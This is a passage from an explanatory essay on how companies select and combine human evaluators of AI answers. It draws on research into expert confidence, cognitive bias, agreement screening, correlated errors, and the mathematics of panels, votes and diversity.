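Before the tournament began, Tetlock had collected political experts' predictions over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) and compared the experts' styles of thinking. He used the name "hedgehogs" for experts who explained events with one big theory, and "foxes" for those who drew on many ideas and were more willing to change their minds. The foxes made better forecasts, although the hedgehogs were more confident. Hedgehogs may still do better in interviews, because a single theory produces quick, consistent answers, while a fox's qualifications can sound like indecision.

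The results from Good Judgment Open agree with Tetlock's, since the best forecasters there expressed more uncertainty than the worst. But Zong and colleagues found the reverse when they compared forecasts by the same person. In 16,044 notes predicting companies' earnings, 19 financial analysts expressed uncertainty less often when their forecasts were more accurate than usual for them. Good forecasters may therefore sound less certain than bad ones, even though each forecaster is more often right when they feel sure. If so, comparing two applicants' confidence could mislead an interviewer, but comparing one evaluator's confidence across many items could show which of their judgments to trust.

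Confidence looked more useful in a study of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a dataset for which more than 3,000 experts score countries' political systems. Their work resembles rating AI answers because several experts score the same case on a fixed scale. In *What makes experts reliable?*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019) randomly chose six of V-Dem's 121 measures, including harassment of journalists and the independence of opposition parties, and looked for what the reliable experts had in common.

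More confident experts were more reliable on five of the six measures. Experts who varied their scores more were more reliable on all six, perhaps because they were following changes in the countries they covered. Experts who showed poor general knowledge by calling Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic were less reliable on four measures.

Experts with a PhD were not consistently more reliable than those with a master's or less, and working at a university made little difference. On four measures, experts with a PhD were less reliable than the few with a professional degree, such as an MBA or a law degree. V-Dem recruits people it already considers experts, so the study cannot show that education is useless, but it gives employers little reason to prefer a PhD among candidates who know the subject.

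The study counted an expert as reliable if their scores followed the same pattern as other experts' scores, after adjusting for how strict each one was. As with OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, someone who noticed a problem that the others missed would be rated less reliable. The confident experts may have known more, or they may have held more conventional opinions.

### Does reasoning ability protect against bias?

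Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. It is a failure of self-knowledge, so it differs from a panel's shared blind spot. West, Meserve and Stanovich found in 2012 that people who did better on several measures of thinking, including self-reported college entrance exam scores, had larger bias blind spots, even though they were generally no less biased when tested.

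Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, checked the finding with an ability test instead of people's reports of their scores. They ran two experiments, with 653 and 404 people, and found a correlation of 0.20 between ability and the bias blind spot in both. The link is small, and its cause is unclear. In the first experiment, people with higher ability rated themselves as less biased. In the second, their self-ratings were similar to other people's self-ratings, but they rated the average person as more biased.

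The wording of the questions may produce much of the effect. Participants read that people tend to show a certain bias before they rate themselves and the average person, so they have new information only about the average person. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the others they tested.

The second experiment also measured six biases directly. More able people were less prone to three of them, including judging a decision by its outcome. They were no less prone to the other three, including the halo effect, in which a general impression of a person affects judgments of their specific qualities. For five of the six biases, people who thought they were less biased than others were not detectably less biased. So asking applicants how biased they are is a poor way to find unbiased evaluators.

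Some researchers have made the stronger claim that skilled reasoners use their skill to defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, and his colleagues tested this by asking Americans to interpret invented data on gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. Among cities without gun control, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21.

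Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84 per cent of those without it (107 of 128), so the data favour gun control. The obvious answer is that gun control is harmful, because 223 is much more than 107. Kahan and his colleagues found that people did better when the correct answer suited their politics, and that this difference was greatest among people who were good with numbers. They attributed this to numerate people accepting the obvious answer when they liked it and doing the arithmetic when they didn't.

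The claim has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, representative sample of Americans. People were again more accurate when the answer suited their politics, but numerate people were more accurate whether or not it did. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also linked numeracy to smaller errors, and found that it did not change how strongly people's attitudes influenced them. Several older studies support Kahan, so the question remains unsettled, but the newer evidence suggests that numeracy makes people more accurate without making them less partisan.

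Open-mindedness may not make people less partisan either. According to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, people who score highly on tests of open-minded thinking are less prone to most cognitive biases, but not to myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence or thinking of arguments. When researchers asked people for arguments on several issues, people gave more for their own position than against it, and their open-mindedness scores did not predict how large the imbalance was. This matters more for an evaluator who judges chatbots' answers about politics than for one who checks physics.

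Ability may also change the pattern of people's errors. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* examined problems that require people to consider how common something is, as in the example of the rare disease. Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Those who did well on the test made smaller errors overall, but their errors leaned more in one direction. The average error was −0.66 for the least reflective group, −3 for the middle group and −11.9 for the most reflective. In the least reflective group, errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. If evaluators behave the same way, a company that chose reflective people would get more accurate individual evaluators but benefit less from averaging their scores.

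### Debaters who persuade themselves

Competitive debaters must be ready to defend either side of a motion, so debating might be ideal preparation for judging arguments. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where the organisers randomly decide who argues for and against each motion. The two groups should start with the same opinions on average, so any difference after they learn their sides must come from the assignment.

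Before the debate started, the debaters' factual beliefs had shifted towards whatever suited their side, and they had become more confident in its position. Hearing the other side for an hour did not remove the effect, and neither did a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it appeared in practised speakers who knew their sides had been assigned at random.

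The study did not compare debaters with people who argue less well, so it is not evidence that articulate people deceive themselves more than others do. It does show that experience in arguing is not enough to prevent self-deception. Evaluators could also deceive themselves this way after a company hires them. A red-teamer who has to argue that a flaw is serious, or a reviewer who has to defend a recommendation to release a model, may become more confident in the conclusion while preparing the argument.

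### Producing arguments, evaluating them and knowing when one is wrong

An essay or an interview mainly tests how well someone produces arguments. The psychologist Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber told ProSocial World in 2018 that people are "biased and lazy" when they produce reasons, but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's. On this view, a person can argue badly for a wrong answer and still recognise a good argument for the right one.

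Mercier illustrates this with a puzzle. Peter is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Henry. Peter is married and Henry is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people want to say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Henry, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Peter is looking at her, and he is married.

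In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people problems with a provably right answer and then showed them arguments against the answers they had chosen. Many people switched to the correct answer, although nothing in the arguments indicated how confident anyone was. Arguments seem to matter in groups as well. In Claidière, Trouche and Mercier's *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

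This is good evidence for wanting at least one evaluator who can explain a flaw to the others. It is hard to reconcile with the poor performance of the tournament's raters, who were also evaluating other people's arguments. The difference may be that readers can check an explanation of the Linda puzzle step by step, but can't check an argument about next year's election that way, so they rely on cues such as length. Evaluators of AI face both kinds of problem. A reviewer can verify a colleague's objection to the arithmetic in a medical answer, but may have to rely on an impression when a colleague argues that a model will be safe to release.

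Mercier's theory also doesn't settle whether the people who produce the best arguments are the best at evaluating them, because he compares the two activities rather than two groups of people. Intelligence and knowledge probably help with both, so the skills are likely to overlap. A company could measure the overlap by having the same applicants write an essay and check other people's answers for flaws the company already knows about.

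Evaluators also need to know when their own judgment is likely to be wrong, so that they can look something up or ask for help. Neither an essay nor a test of accuracy measures this directly, and an interviewer may mistake a candidate's doubts for ignorance. Suppose two evaluators each judge 100 answers and get 20 wrong. One marks 30 judgments as doubtful, and 18 of the 20 mistakes are among them, so a company can catch most of the mistakes by checking those 30. The other is equally sure of everything, so the company would have to check about 90 judgments to expect to catch 18 mistakes.

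## Why would people chosen the same way make the same mistakes?

People chosen the same way may make the same mistakes because they look at the same cues and weigh them similarly. Even evaluators who weigh the cues differently will often agree, because the cues tend to appear together. A fluent answer is often detailed and well sourced. If that answer is wrong, it can mislead an evaluator who cares most about fluency as well as one who cares most about detail or sources.

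### How two evaluators come to agree

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. Each judge sees the same cues, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results, with some random noise. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so a cue's weight is its share of the judgment. The correlation between two judges' scores then depends on five quantities:

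- *N*, the number of cues.
- *c*, the average correlation between the cues.
- *v*, the variance of a judge's weights. It is zero if the judge weighs every cue equally and highest if the judge relies on a single cue.
- *s*, the similarity of the two judges' weights, measured as a correlation.
- *d*, the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance of the noise divided by the variance the scores would have without it.

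If the two judges are equally noisy and weigh the cues equally unevenly, the correlation *r* between their scores is:

shared = c + (1 − c) × [(N − 1) × s × v + 1/N]

total = {c + (1 − c) × [(N − 1) × v + 1/N]} × (1 + d)

r = shared / total

"Shared" is how much the two judges' scores vary together, and "total" is how much each judge's scores vary, including noise. The judges' scores correlate more when there are more cues, when the cues correlate more with each other, and when the judges weigh them more similarly. The scores correlate less when the judges are noisier or weigh the cues more unevenly.

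Suppose evaluators judge medical answers by five cues: fluency, detail, cited sources, a confident tone and correct arithmetic. The average correlation between the cues is 0.2, and the noise-to-signal ratio is 0.25. The variance of each evaluator's weights is 0.03, which results from giving half the weight to one cue, a fifth to another and a tenth to each of the other three. The total is then [0.2 + 0.8 × (4 × 0.03 + 0.2)] × 1.25 = 0.57.

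If the evaluators' weights are unrelated, the shared part is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, and the correlation between their scores is 0.36 / 0.57, or about 0.63. If their weights have a similarity of 0.8, the shared part rises to about 0.44 and the correlation to about 0.77.

So most of the correlation is there even when the evaluators' priorities have nothing in common. Changing the correlation between the cues shows why:

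| Correlation between cues | Evaluators' correlation if weights are unrelated | Evaluators' correlation if weights have a similarity of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

When cues are correlated, an evaluator who favours sources and one who favours detail reward many of the same answers. But the evaluators' scores have a correlation of 0.50 even when the cues are unrelated, because each evaluator gives some weight to every cue. If each relied on a single, different cue, the correlation in the original example would be only 0.16. A company that wants independent evaluators should therefore care more about whether they check different things than whether they rank the same things differently. Broomell and Budescu similarly advise people who consult experts to ask whether the experts use overlapping sets of cues.

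They found that the correlation between cues usually matters more than the similarity of the weights, especially when there are many cues. This weakens the case against selection filters, because if a filter only makes evaluators' priorities more alike, it adds to a correlation between evaluators that would have been substantial anyway.

### A test on baseball fans

Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 self-proclaimed baseball experts who played in fantasy leagues. The experts estimated the value of 40 players from a few statistics, without seeing the players' names. A few days later they judged a second set of 40, half of them repeated from the first, so the researchers could measure how much each expert's judgments varied by chance. The researchers also used the judgments to work out how much weight each expert gave to each statistic.

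The experts worked in four groups, each with a different set of statistics. The average correlation between experts ranged from 0.61 in the group whose statistics were least correlated to 0.88 in the group whose statistics were most correlated. The model's predictions for all four groups were within 0.08 of the observed correlations. But each group had only three to five members, and the predictions used weights and noise estimated from the same experts. The test therefore supports the way the model combines its parts, but it doesn't show that anyone could predict how much a new panel would agree before seeing its judgments.

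### How selection could align evaluators' priorities

Shared training is the most obvious way for evaluators to acquire similar weights. Broomell and Budescu quote the decision theorist Peter Morris, who observed in 1986 that experts in a field often work from the same information, learn similar methods and discuss their views openly. Two doctors who learned the same warning signs will look for them in a chatbot's answer, and both may miss a danger their training didn't cover.

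People with the same training can still judge differently. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn found that expert pathologists examining biopsy slides differed widely in how they weighed what they saw. Arbuzov summarises studies of interviews and performance reviews, which also had mixed results. In one, 54 candidates each went through nine short interviews. Some had two university staff as interviewers, some had two members of the community and some had one of each. Ratings differed most within the mixed pairs, so interviewers with the same background agreed more.

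The other study covered managers who were each rated by seven people, including bosses, colleagues and subordinates. Individual raters' quirks accounted for more than half of the variation in the ratings, and effects common to raters in the same role were small. This suggests that people in the same role don't judge very similarly. But averaging doesn't remove shared effects, so even a small one can be a large part of the error that remains in a big panel's average rating.

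*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) provides a little evidence on people who compare AI responses. Raters chose the better of two responses and gave a reason, such as accuracy, helpfulness or concision. The study tested whether raters' reasons were linked to how much they agreed, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.055). Stated reasons are also an imperfect guide to how much weight raters give each quality, since a rater may call an answer "more accurate" when it was only more fluent.

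#### Screening for agreement

Screening for agreement with staff, as OpenAI did with its 75 per cent cutoffs for InstructGPT, selects more directly for similar weights. Candidates who care about the same cues as the staff will tend to reach the same verdicts and pass. If two successful candidates' weights each have a correlation of 0.9 with the staff's and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other will be about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Even if the two have never met, this raises the correlation between their scores in the five-cue example from 0.63 to about 0.77.

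Researchers who collect ratings of arguments often select people this way. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviewed datasets of such ratings and found that the main reasons for choosing raters were consistency with experts, expertise and command of the language. For three datasets, researchers excluded people whose ratings were inconsistent with other raters'. Where their background was reported, in-house raters had a higher education, and many had studied language technology or a related field.

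Agreement screening can also fail at its main purpose of removing careless people. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the people who hadn't done the task properly, known as spammers. In one dataset, 123 people, including 19 spammers, had rated 350 items for a study of AI safety. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, including 40 spammers. The filters often kept spammers and removed people who genuinely disagreed. They worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent of people. Once they removed more than about 5 per cent, the average answer moved further from that of the genuine participants.

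The filters failed partly because they treat unusual answers as a sign of carelessness. Most spammers gave a mix of answers similar to everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. If 80 of 100 chatbot replies are safe, someone who marks every reply "safe" without reading will be right about 80 of them, and may agree with the panel more than a careful reader with unusual concerns. However, both datasets involved subjective questions. On a question of fact, a person who disagrees with everyone else may simply be wrong.

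Screening may also change how people judge after a company hires them. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers in the Global South who set aside their own views and guessed "what the requester wants" because they might otherwise not be paid. Requesters also have a reason to remove people who disagree, since this is an easy way to improve their score on the standard measures of agreement.

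Psychologists have argued about whether experts ought to agree. Einhorn considered it one of the necessary conditions for expertise that experts identify the same cues and weigh them similarly. David Weiss and James Shanteau replied that agreeing with other experts is neither necessary nor sufficient. They preferred to look for people who judge different cases differently and give the same case the same verdict each time. A company could test applicants for both abilities without using its own staff's verdicts as the standard, although a consistent evaluator can still make the same mistake every time.

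#### A writing test

A writing test might select people who overvalue fluency. Someone who has worked hard on their prose may admire good prose in a chatbot's answer and take it as a sign of careful thought. The staff who mark the test may also favour applicants who share their taste in writing. If so, the test would fill a panel with people who are all prone to missing mistakes in well-written answers.

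The idea that good writers are more easily swayed by polished prose is a hypothesis, and the opposite is also plausible. An experienced editor knows how easily a confident paragraph can hide a weak argument, so good writers may be harder to impress than bad ones. A company could check by having people who passed its writing test and people who failed it judge the same answers, in both polished and clumsy versions. If polish raised the first group's scores more, the test would be selecting people who are more easily swayed by it.

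### Getting in on eloquence or on knowledge

A company may also give applicants a combined score for eloquence and knowledge, so that a strong performance on one makes up for a weak performance on the other. This can produce a misleading pattern among the people it hires. Suppose that among 400 applicants, eloquence and knowledge are unrelated:

| | Knowledgeable | Not knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
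| Eloquent | 100 | 100 |
| Not eloquent | 100 | 100 |

The company hires everyone who is eloquent, knowledgeable or both, and rejects the 100 who are neither. Only half of the eloquent hires are knowledgeable, while all of the other hires are, because they couldn't have been hired without knowledge. So although eloquence is unrelated to knowledge among the applicants, the eloquent hires are less likely to be knowledgeable than the rest.

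Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital data in 1946. Arbuzov points out that it also applies to luck. Among candidates who pass, those who had a good day tend to have less ability than those who had a bad day, because the good day made up for some of the ability they lacked.

Eloquence and knowledge are probably somewhat related among real applicants, since the tournament forecasters who gave better explanations also tended to be more accurate. Selecting on the combined score would then weaken the relationship but might not reverse it. If the two are unrelated among applicants, setting a separate pass mark for each avoids the problem, because being strong in one can't make up for being weak in the other.

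The paradox alone doesn't make evaluators more alike. Hiring people for either quality could produce a varied panel, where some members write well and others know the subject. The danger comes if the panel then discusses its verdicts and defers to whoever speaks best. The most persuasive members would be less likely than the others to know the answer, even if eloquence and knowledge were unrelated among the applicants. And if a company gives eloquence so much weight that it hires hardly anyone for knowledge, the panel could lack people who would notice a factual mistake.

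### How strongly experts agree

Experts in several fields produce highly correlated judgments. Broomell and Budescu collected the following figures from earlier studies:

| Field | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sports forecasting | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Economic modelling | 0.82 to 0.96 |
| Medicine | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Advertising sales at *Time* magazine | 0.60 on average |

The economic figures come from *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986), which studied four models that predicted American economic growth between 1971 and 1982. The figures are correlations between the models' errors, so they directly measure how much the models erred together. But they describe forecasting models, not people, and some of the shared error may have been unavoidable. A sudden rise in oil prices, for example, could have made all four forecasts too optimistic even if the economists had done their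 work well. An evaluator checking a chatbot's arithmetic can avoid this kind of error because the right answer already exists.

Ashton and Ashton (1985), in *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts*, describe the *Time* study. Thirteen employees of the company's other magazines forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* would sell in a year, based on five pieces of information, such as the total sold that quarter and the number that advertisers had already booked for the year. Each person made 42 forecasts, and individual forecasts were wrong by 10.5 per cent on average. Averaging five people's forecasts reduced the error to 7.7 per cent, but averaging all 13 reduced it only to 7.2 per cent. The forecasters shared most of the remaining error, whether because they misread the information or because it wasn't enough to predict sales.

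Ashton and Ashton also tried giving more weight to the forecasts of senior staff, which made the averages less accurate than treating everyone equally. It worked much better to have an experienced executive who knew the forecasters rank them by how accurate they were likely to be.

### Why agreement doesn't prove shared error

Good judges agree partly because they are right. If two evaluators' scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, and their errors are independent, their scores will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other. That is as high as some of the figures for experts, even though the evaluators share no errors. Accuracy may also explain part of the agreement in the medical figures. These come from doctors' estimates of whether intensive-care patients would survive, which Winkler and Poses analysed in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of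 Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*. All four groups of doctors were reasonably well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70 per cent of the patients they gave a 70 per cent chance of survival did survive.

Accuracy can't explain all of the agreement among the baseball experts. Their estimates correlated with the players' actual value at 0.66 on average, so if their errors had been independent, the estimates should have correlated with each other at only about 0.44. The observed correlations were between 0.61 and 0.88. The experts were reading the same statistics, so they made the same mistakes when those statistics were misleading.

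Agreement also depends on what people are judging. Arbuzov cites a study of 2,076 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the estimated agreement between individual reviewers was 0.34 across all the applications but zero among the top-ranked ones. It is easier to agree that an excellent proposal is better than a terrible one than to agree on the order of two good ones. So a company that tests its evaluators on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers could find high agreement that disappears on difficult cases.

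Correlation can miss shared error too. If every evaluator scores every answer two points too high, their scores can still correlate perfectly with the truth, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. Broomell and Budescu assume that judges have no such bias, so their model covers whether evaluators rank answers in the same wrong order, but not whether the whole panel is too lenient.

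### When a filter removes noise

A good filter may raise agreement by removing noise, which is the best reply to the worry about selection. Careful people judge more consistently, so they agree more with each other and with their own earlier judgments. *Tracing How Annotators Think* found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. Broomell and Budescu remark that it would not be sensible to seek out unreliable experts just because their opinions were less correlated.

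The example with five cues shows how similar the two kinds of agreement can look. Suppose that each cue has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, and that a company considers two new filters. One filter selects evaluators whose weights are alike, and the other selects evaluators with less noise:

| Panel | Correlation between evaluators | Validity of one evaluator | Validity of the average of five |
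|---|---|---|---|
| No new filter | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Filter for similar weights (similarity of 0.8) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Filter for less noise (noise-to-signal ratio of 0.05) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Both filters make the evaluators agree more, by almost the same amount. But the filter that makes their weights more similar makes the panel's average less accurate, while the filter that reduces noise makes it more accurate. A company that measured only agreement would prefer the first filter, because it raises agreement slightly more.

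The calculation assumes that all five cues are equally informative, which biases it against filters that align people's priorities. If correct arithmetic were a much better sign of a good answer than a confident tone, selecting people who cared most about arithmetic would make their weights more alike and their judgments more accurate. Screening for agreement with staff could have this effect if the staff pay attention to the right cues.

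A company could check for noise the way the baseball study did, by giving evaluators some of the same items again after a delay. If a new filter makes evaluators agree more with each other but no more with their own earlier judgments, reduced noise is probably not the reason. The company would then need items with known answers to find out whether its evaluators had become more accurate or only more alike.

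## When does a mixed panel beat a panel of the best individuals?

A mixed panel beats a panel of the best individuals when its members' errors differ enough to make up for their lower accuracy. It also needs enough members for those errors to cancel out. A company that wants a single evaluator should pick the best one, but the more members a panel has, the more it matters whether they make the same errors. Experiments broadly support this, though they also show that a few people with good track records can be hard to beat.

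### What averaging removes

Suppose *n* evaluators score the same answers and a company averages their scores. Each evaluator's error includes a bias, *b*, that is the same for all evaluators and all answers, such as scoring everything a point too high. The rest of the error varies from answer to answer, with variance *s*² for each evaluator and correlation *r* between any two evaluators.

Averaging leaves the bias unchanged but reduces the varying error. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are *n* variances of *s*² and *n* × (*n* − 1) covariances of *r* × *s*², and dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average. The panel's average squared error is therefore:

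error = b² + s² × [1 + (n − 1) × r] / n

As the panel grows, the second term shrinks towards *r* × *s*². If the varying errors are independent, *r* is zero, so this limit is zero.

For example, suppose the shared bias is one point, the varying error has a standard deviation of two points, and *r* is 0.4. One evaluator is typically wrong by about 2.2 points (the square root of the average squared error). A panel of nine is typically wrong by 1.7 points, and adding another 91 evaluators only reduces this to 1.6.

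Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived a formula for the effective number. When every pair of errors has the same correlation, it is:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Arbuzov's panel of twelve evaluators with biases correlated at 0.9 gives 12 / 10.9, or 1.1. Lower correlations also limit a panel severely:

| Correlation between errors | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators | 30 evaluators | Upper limit |
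|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The effective number of evaluators can't exceed 1 / *r*, however many people the company hires. With a correlation of 0.7, thirty evaluators are worth less than two independent ones. The effective number also leaves out the shared bias, so it can make a panel look better than it is.

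### What happens to a majority vote

Some panels vote to approve or reject an answer instead of scoring it. The best-known argument for making such panels large is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, the group's chance of reaching the right verdict rises toward certainty as it grows. Larger groups do worse if each voter is right less than half the time. *13 theorems in search of truth*, by Grofman, Owen and Feld, collects many later results that build on this theorem, all for choices between two options.

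If each evaluator is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of nine is right 73 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of a chatbot's answers are straightforward, and each evaluator judges 80 per cent of those correctly. The other 40 per cent are misleading, perhaps because they are fluent but wrong, and each evaluator judges only 40 per cent of those correctly.

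A single evaluator is right 64 per cent of the time overall. A majority vote of seven is right 70 per cent of the time, but a majority vote of 101 is right only 61 per cent of the time. The large panel does worse than one evaluator chosen at random because it gets nearly every straightforward answer right and nearly every misleading answer wrong. This happens even if the panel's members never talk to each other, as long as they find the same answers misleading.

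Real groups may also have a best size. Mirta Galesic and her colleagues found, according to the Santa Fe Institute, that groups of about five to seven randomly selected people are likely to outperform larger ones on choices such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. A company that doubles the number of its evaluators because of doubts about them could therefore make its verdicts less accurate.

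### How much accuracy is variety worth?

The psychologist Robin Hogarth published a formula in 1978 for weighing accuracy against variety. Broomell and Budescu give it in this form, where *v* is the average validity of the panel's members and *r* is now the average correlation between their judgments:

group validity = v × √(n / [1 + (n − 1) × r])

The square root contains the same expression as the effective number, but *r* is the correlation between judgments in Hogarth's version and between errors in Clemen and Winkler's. Judgments correlate partly because evaluators are right together. A company can measure Hogarth's *r* without knowing any correct answers, but it needs items with known answers to measure *v*.

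Suppose a company can hire selected judges, who each have a validity of 0.60 but whose judgments have a correlation of 0.70. Or it can hire mixed judges, who have a validity of only 0.50 but a correlation of 0.30. These numbers are illustrative, since no one seems to have measured both quantities for AI evaluators hired in different ways. The table also includes a mixed panel whose judgments have a correlation of 0.55:

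| Members | Selected panel | Mixed panel, correlation 0.30 | Mixed panel, correlation 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Upper limit | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

With a correlation of 0.30, a mixed panel does worse than a panel of the best individuals at one or two members, slightly better starting at three, and much better at nine. With a correlation of 0.55, it does worse at every size. A mixed panel of any size can win only if its correlation is below about 0.49.

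Lower accuracy among the mixed judges can also reverse the result. If their correlation stays at 0.30 but their validity is 0.40, a panel of nine reaches 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the selected panel. The mixed panel would overtake the selected one only if both had more than 51 members.

The example's inputs for the mixed panel are also optimistic. Once the correct answers are taken into account, the remaining correlation between two judges is (*r* − *v*²) / (1 − *v*²). This is 0.53 for the selected judges but only 0.07 for the mixed judges, so the mixed judges in the example err almost independently. The same calculation gives roughly 0.3 to 0.8 for Broomell and Budescu's baseball experts. If the mixed judges' remaining correlation were 0.3, their judgments would have a correlation of 0.48, and the mixed panel would need 29 members to overtake the selected panel. People with different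 CVs may still rely on the same cues, so a company shouldn't assume that they will make different mistakes.

Changing one member of a panel can be enough to improve it. If a third judge with a validity of only 0.40 joins two of the selected judges, and the newcomer's judgments have a correlation of 0.20 with each of theirs, the panel's validity rises to 0.70. Adding another selected judge instead would raise it only to 0.67. Even a panel of nine selected judges would do no better than this mixed panel of three.

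Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues would favour the less skilled candidate in this kind of case. Their mathematical analysis in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) found that a group gains most over its individual members when their judgments are as negatively correlated as possible, not merely independent, so the best person to add is the one who differs most from the rest. They compare this to an investor buying an asset that does well when the others do badly.

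A candidate can differ from the panel by being careless, and accurate candidates can't differ from each other very much. It is therefore more useful to check whether a candidate is right about things the others get wrong.

### Page's diversity prediction theorem

People often justify mixed groups with the diversity prediction theorem, which the social scientist Scott Page popularised:

(error of the average)² = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

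The "diversity" in the theorem's name is the variance of the estimates. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, even if the panel members estimate badly or copy each other.

The three reviewers who gave 7, 8 and 9 to a medical answer that deserved a 1 show how the identity works, along with two other possible panels:

| Scores | Members' average squared error | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
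|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | 49.7 | 0.7 | 49 |
| 6, 8, 10 | 51.7 | 2.7 | 49 |
| 2, 7, 9 | 33.7 | 8.7 | 25 |

The panel that gave 6, 8 and 10 is four times as diverse as the original one, but its average is just as wrong, because its members' average squared error grew by the same amount as their diversity. The panel that gave 2, 7 and 9 does better because one member gave the bad answer a low score. The theorem guarantees only that a panel's average has no greater squared error than its members have on average, so a more diverse panel isn't necessarily more accurate.

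Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied American economists' forecasts from a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. When the economists disagreed more about the size of the economy, their average forecast tended to be less accurate. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.31 for forecasts of the current quarter and 0.14 for forecasts a year ahead. A company therefore can't treat a spread of opinions as evidence that its panel will be right. But the result doesn't show that a varied panel does worse than a uniform one on the same question, because disagreement was partly a sign that the question was hard.

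Across 8,650 sets of forecasts, the average forecast beat most of the economists only 67 per cent of the time. Reia and Fontanari also simulated economists whose forecasts were just as spread out but centred on the true value. The average of those forecasts beat most of the simulated economists 99.8 per cent of the time. The difference is largely due to error that the real economists shared.

### Does diversity "trump" ability?

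Lu Hong and Page made a stronger claim in 2004, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated problem solvers looking for the highest of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random height. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checked the points those distances ahead, moved if it found a higher one, and stopped when none was higher. In a group, each solver continued from where the previous one had stopped.

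Ten solvers picked at random usually reached a higher point than the ten that did best alone. The best solvers tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places, while a random group was more likely to include a solver that could keep going. Hong and Page also proved a theorem with the same conclusion, which they summarised as diversity trumping ability.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that some solver can improve on any solution short of the best one. It also draws the best solvers from a pool so large that they are all copies of one solver. The copies can't help each other, while a large enough random group will include every solver it needs. Thompson argued that the conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions and has no bearing on real groups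 of people. She also found a mistake in the theorem that took an extra assumption to fix, and argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity.

Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random groups do well in the simulation because random selection produces solvers with different steps. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the original result depends on the problem, and they warned against reading it too broadly. When neighbouring points have similar heights, a solver that does well in one place tends to do well in others, and a group of the best solvers can win.

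Singer's defence seems right about the simulation, but Thompson's complaint about the theorem still holds. A company never chooses between ten identical experts and an unlimited supply of varied ones. The simulation also makes cooperation easier than it is on most panels, because every solver can see which of two points is higher, so the whole group accepts any improvement that one member finds.

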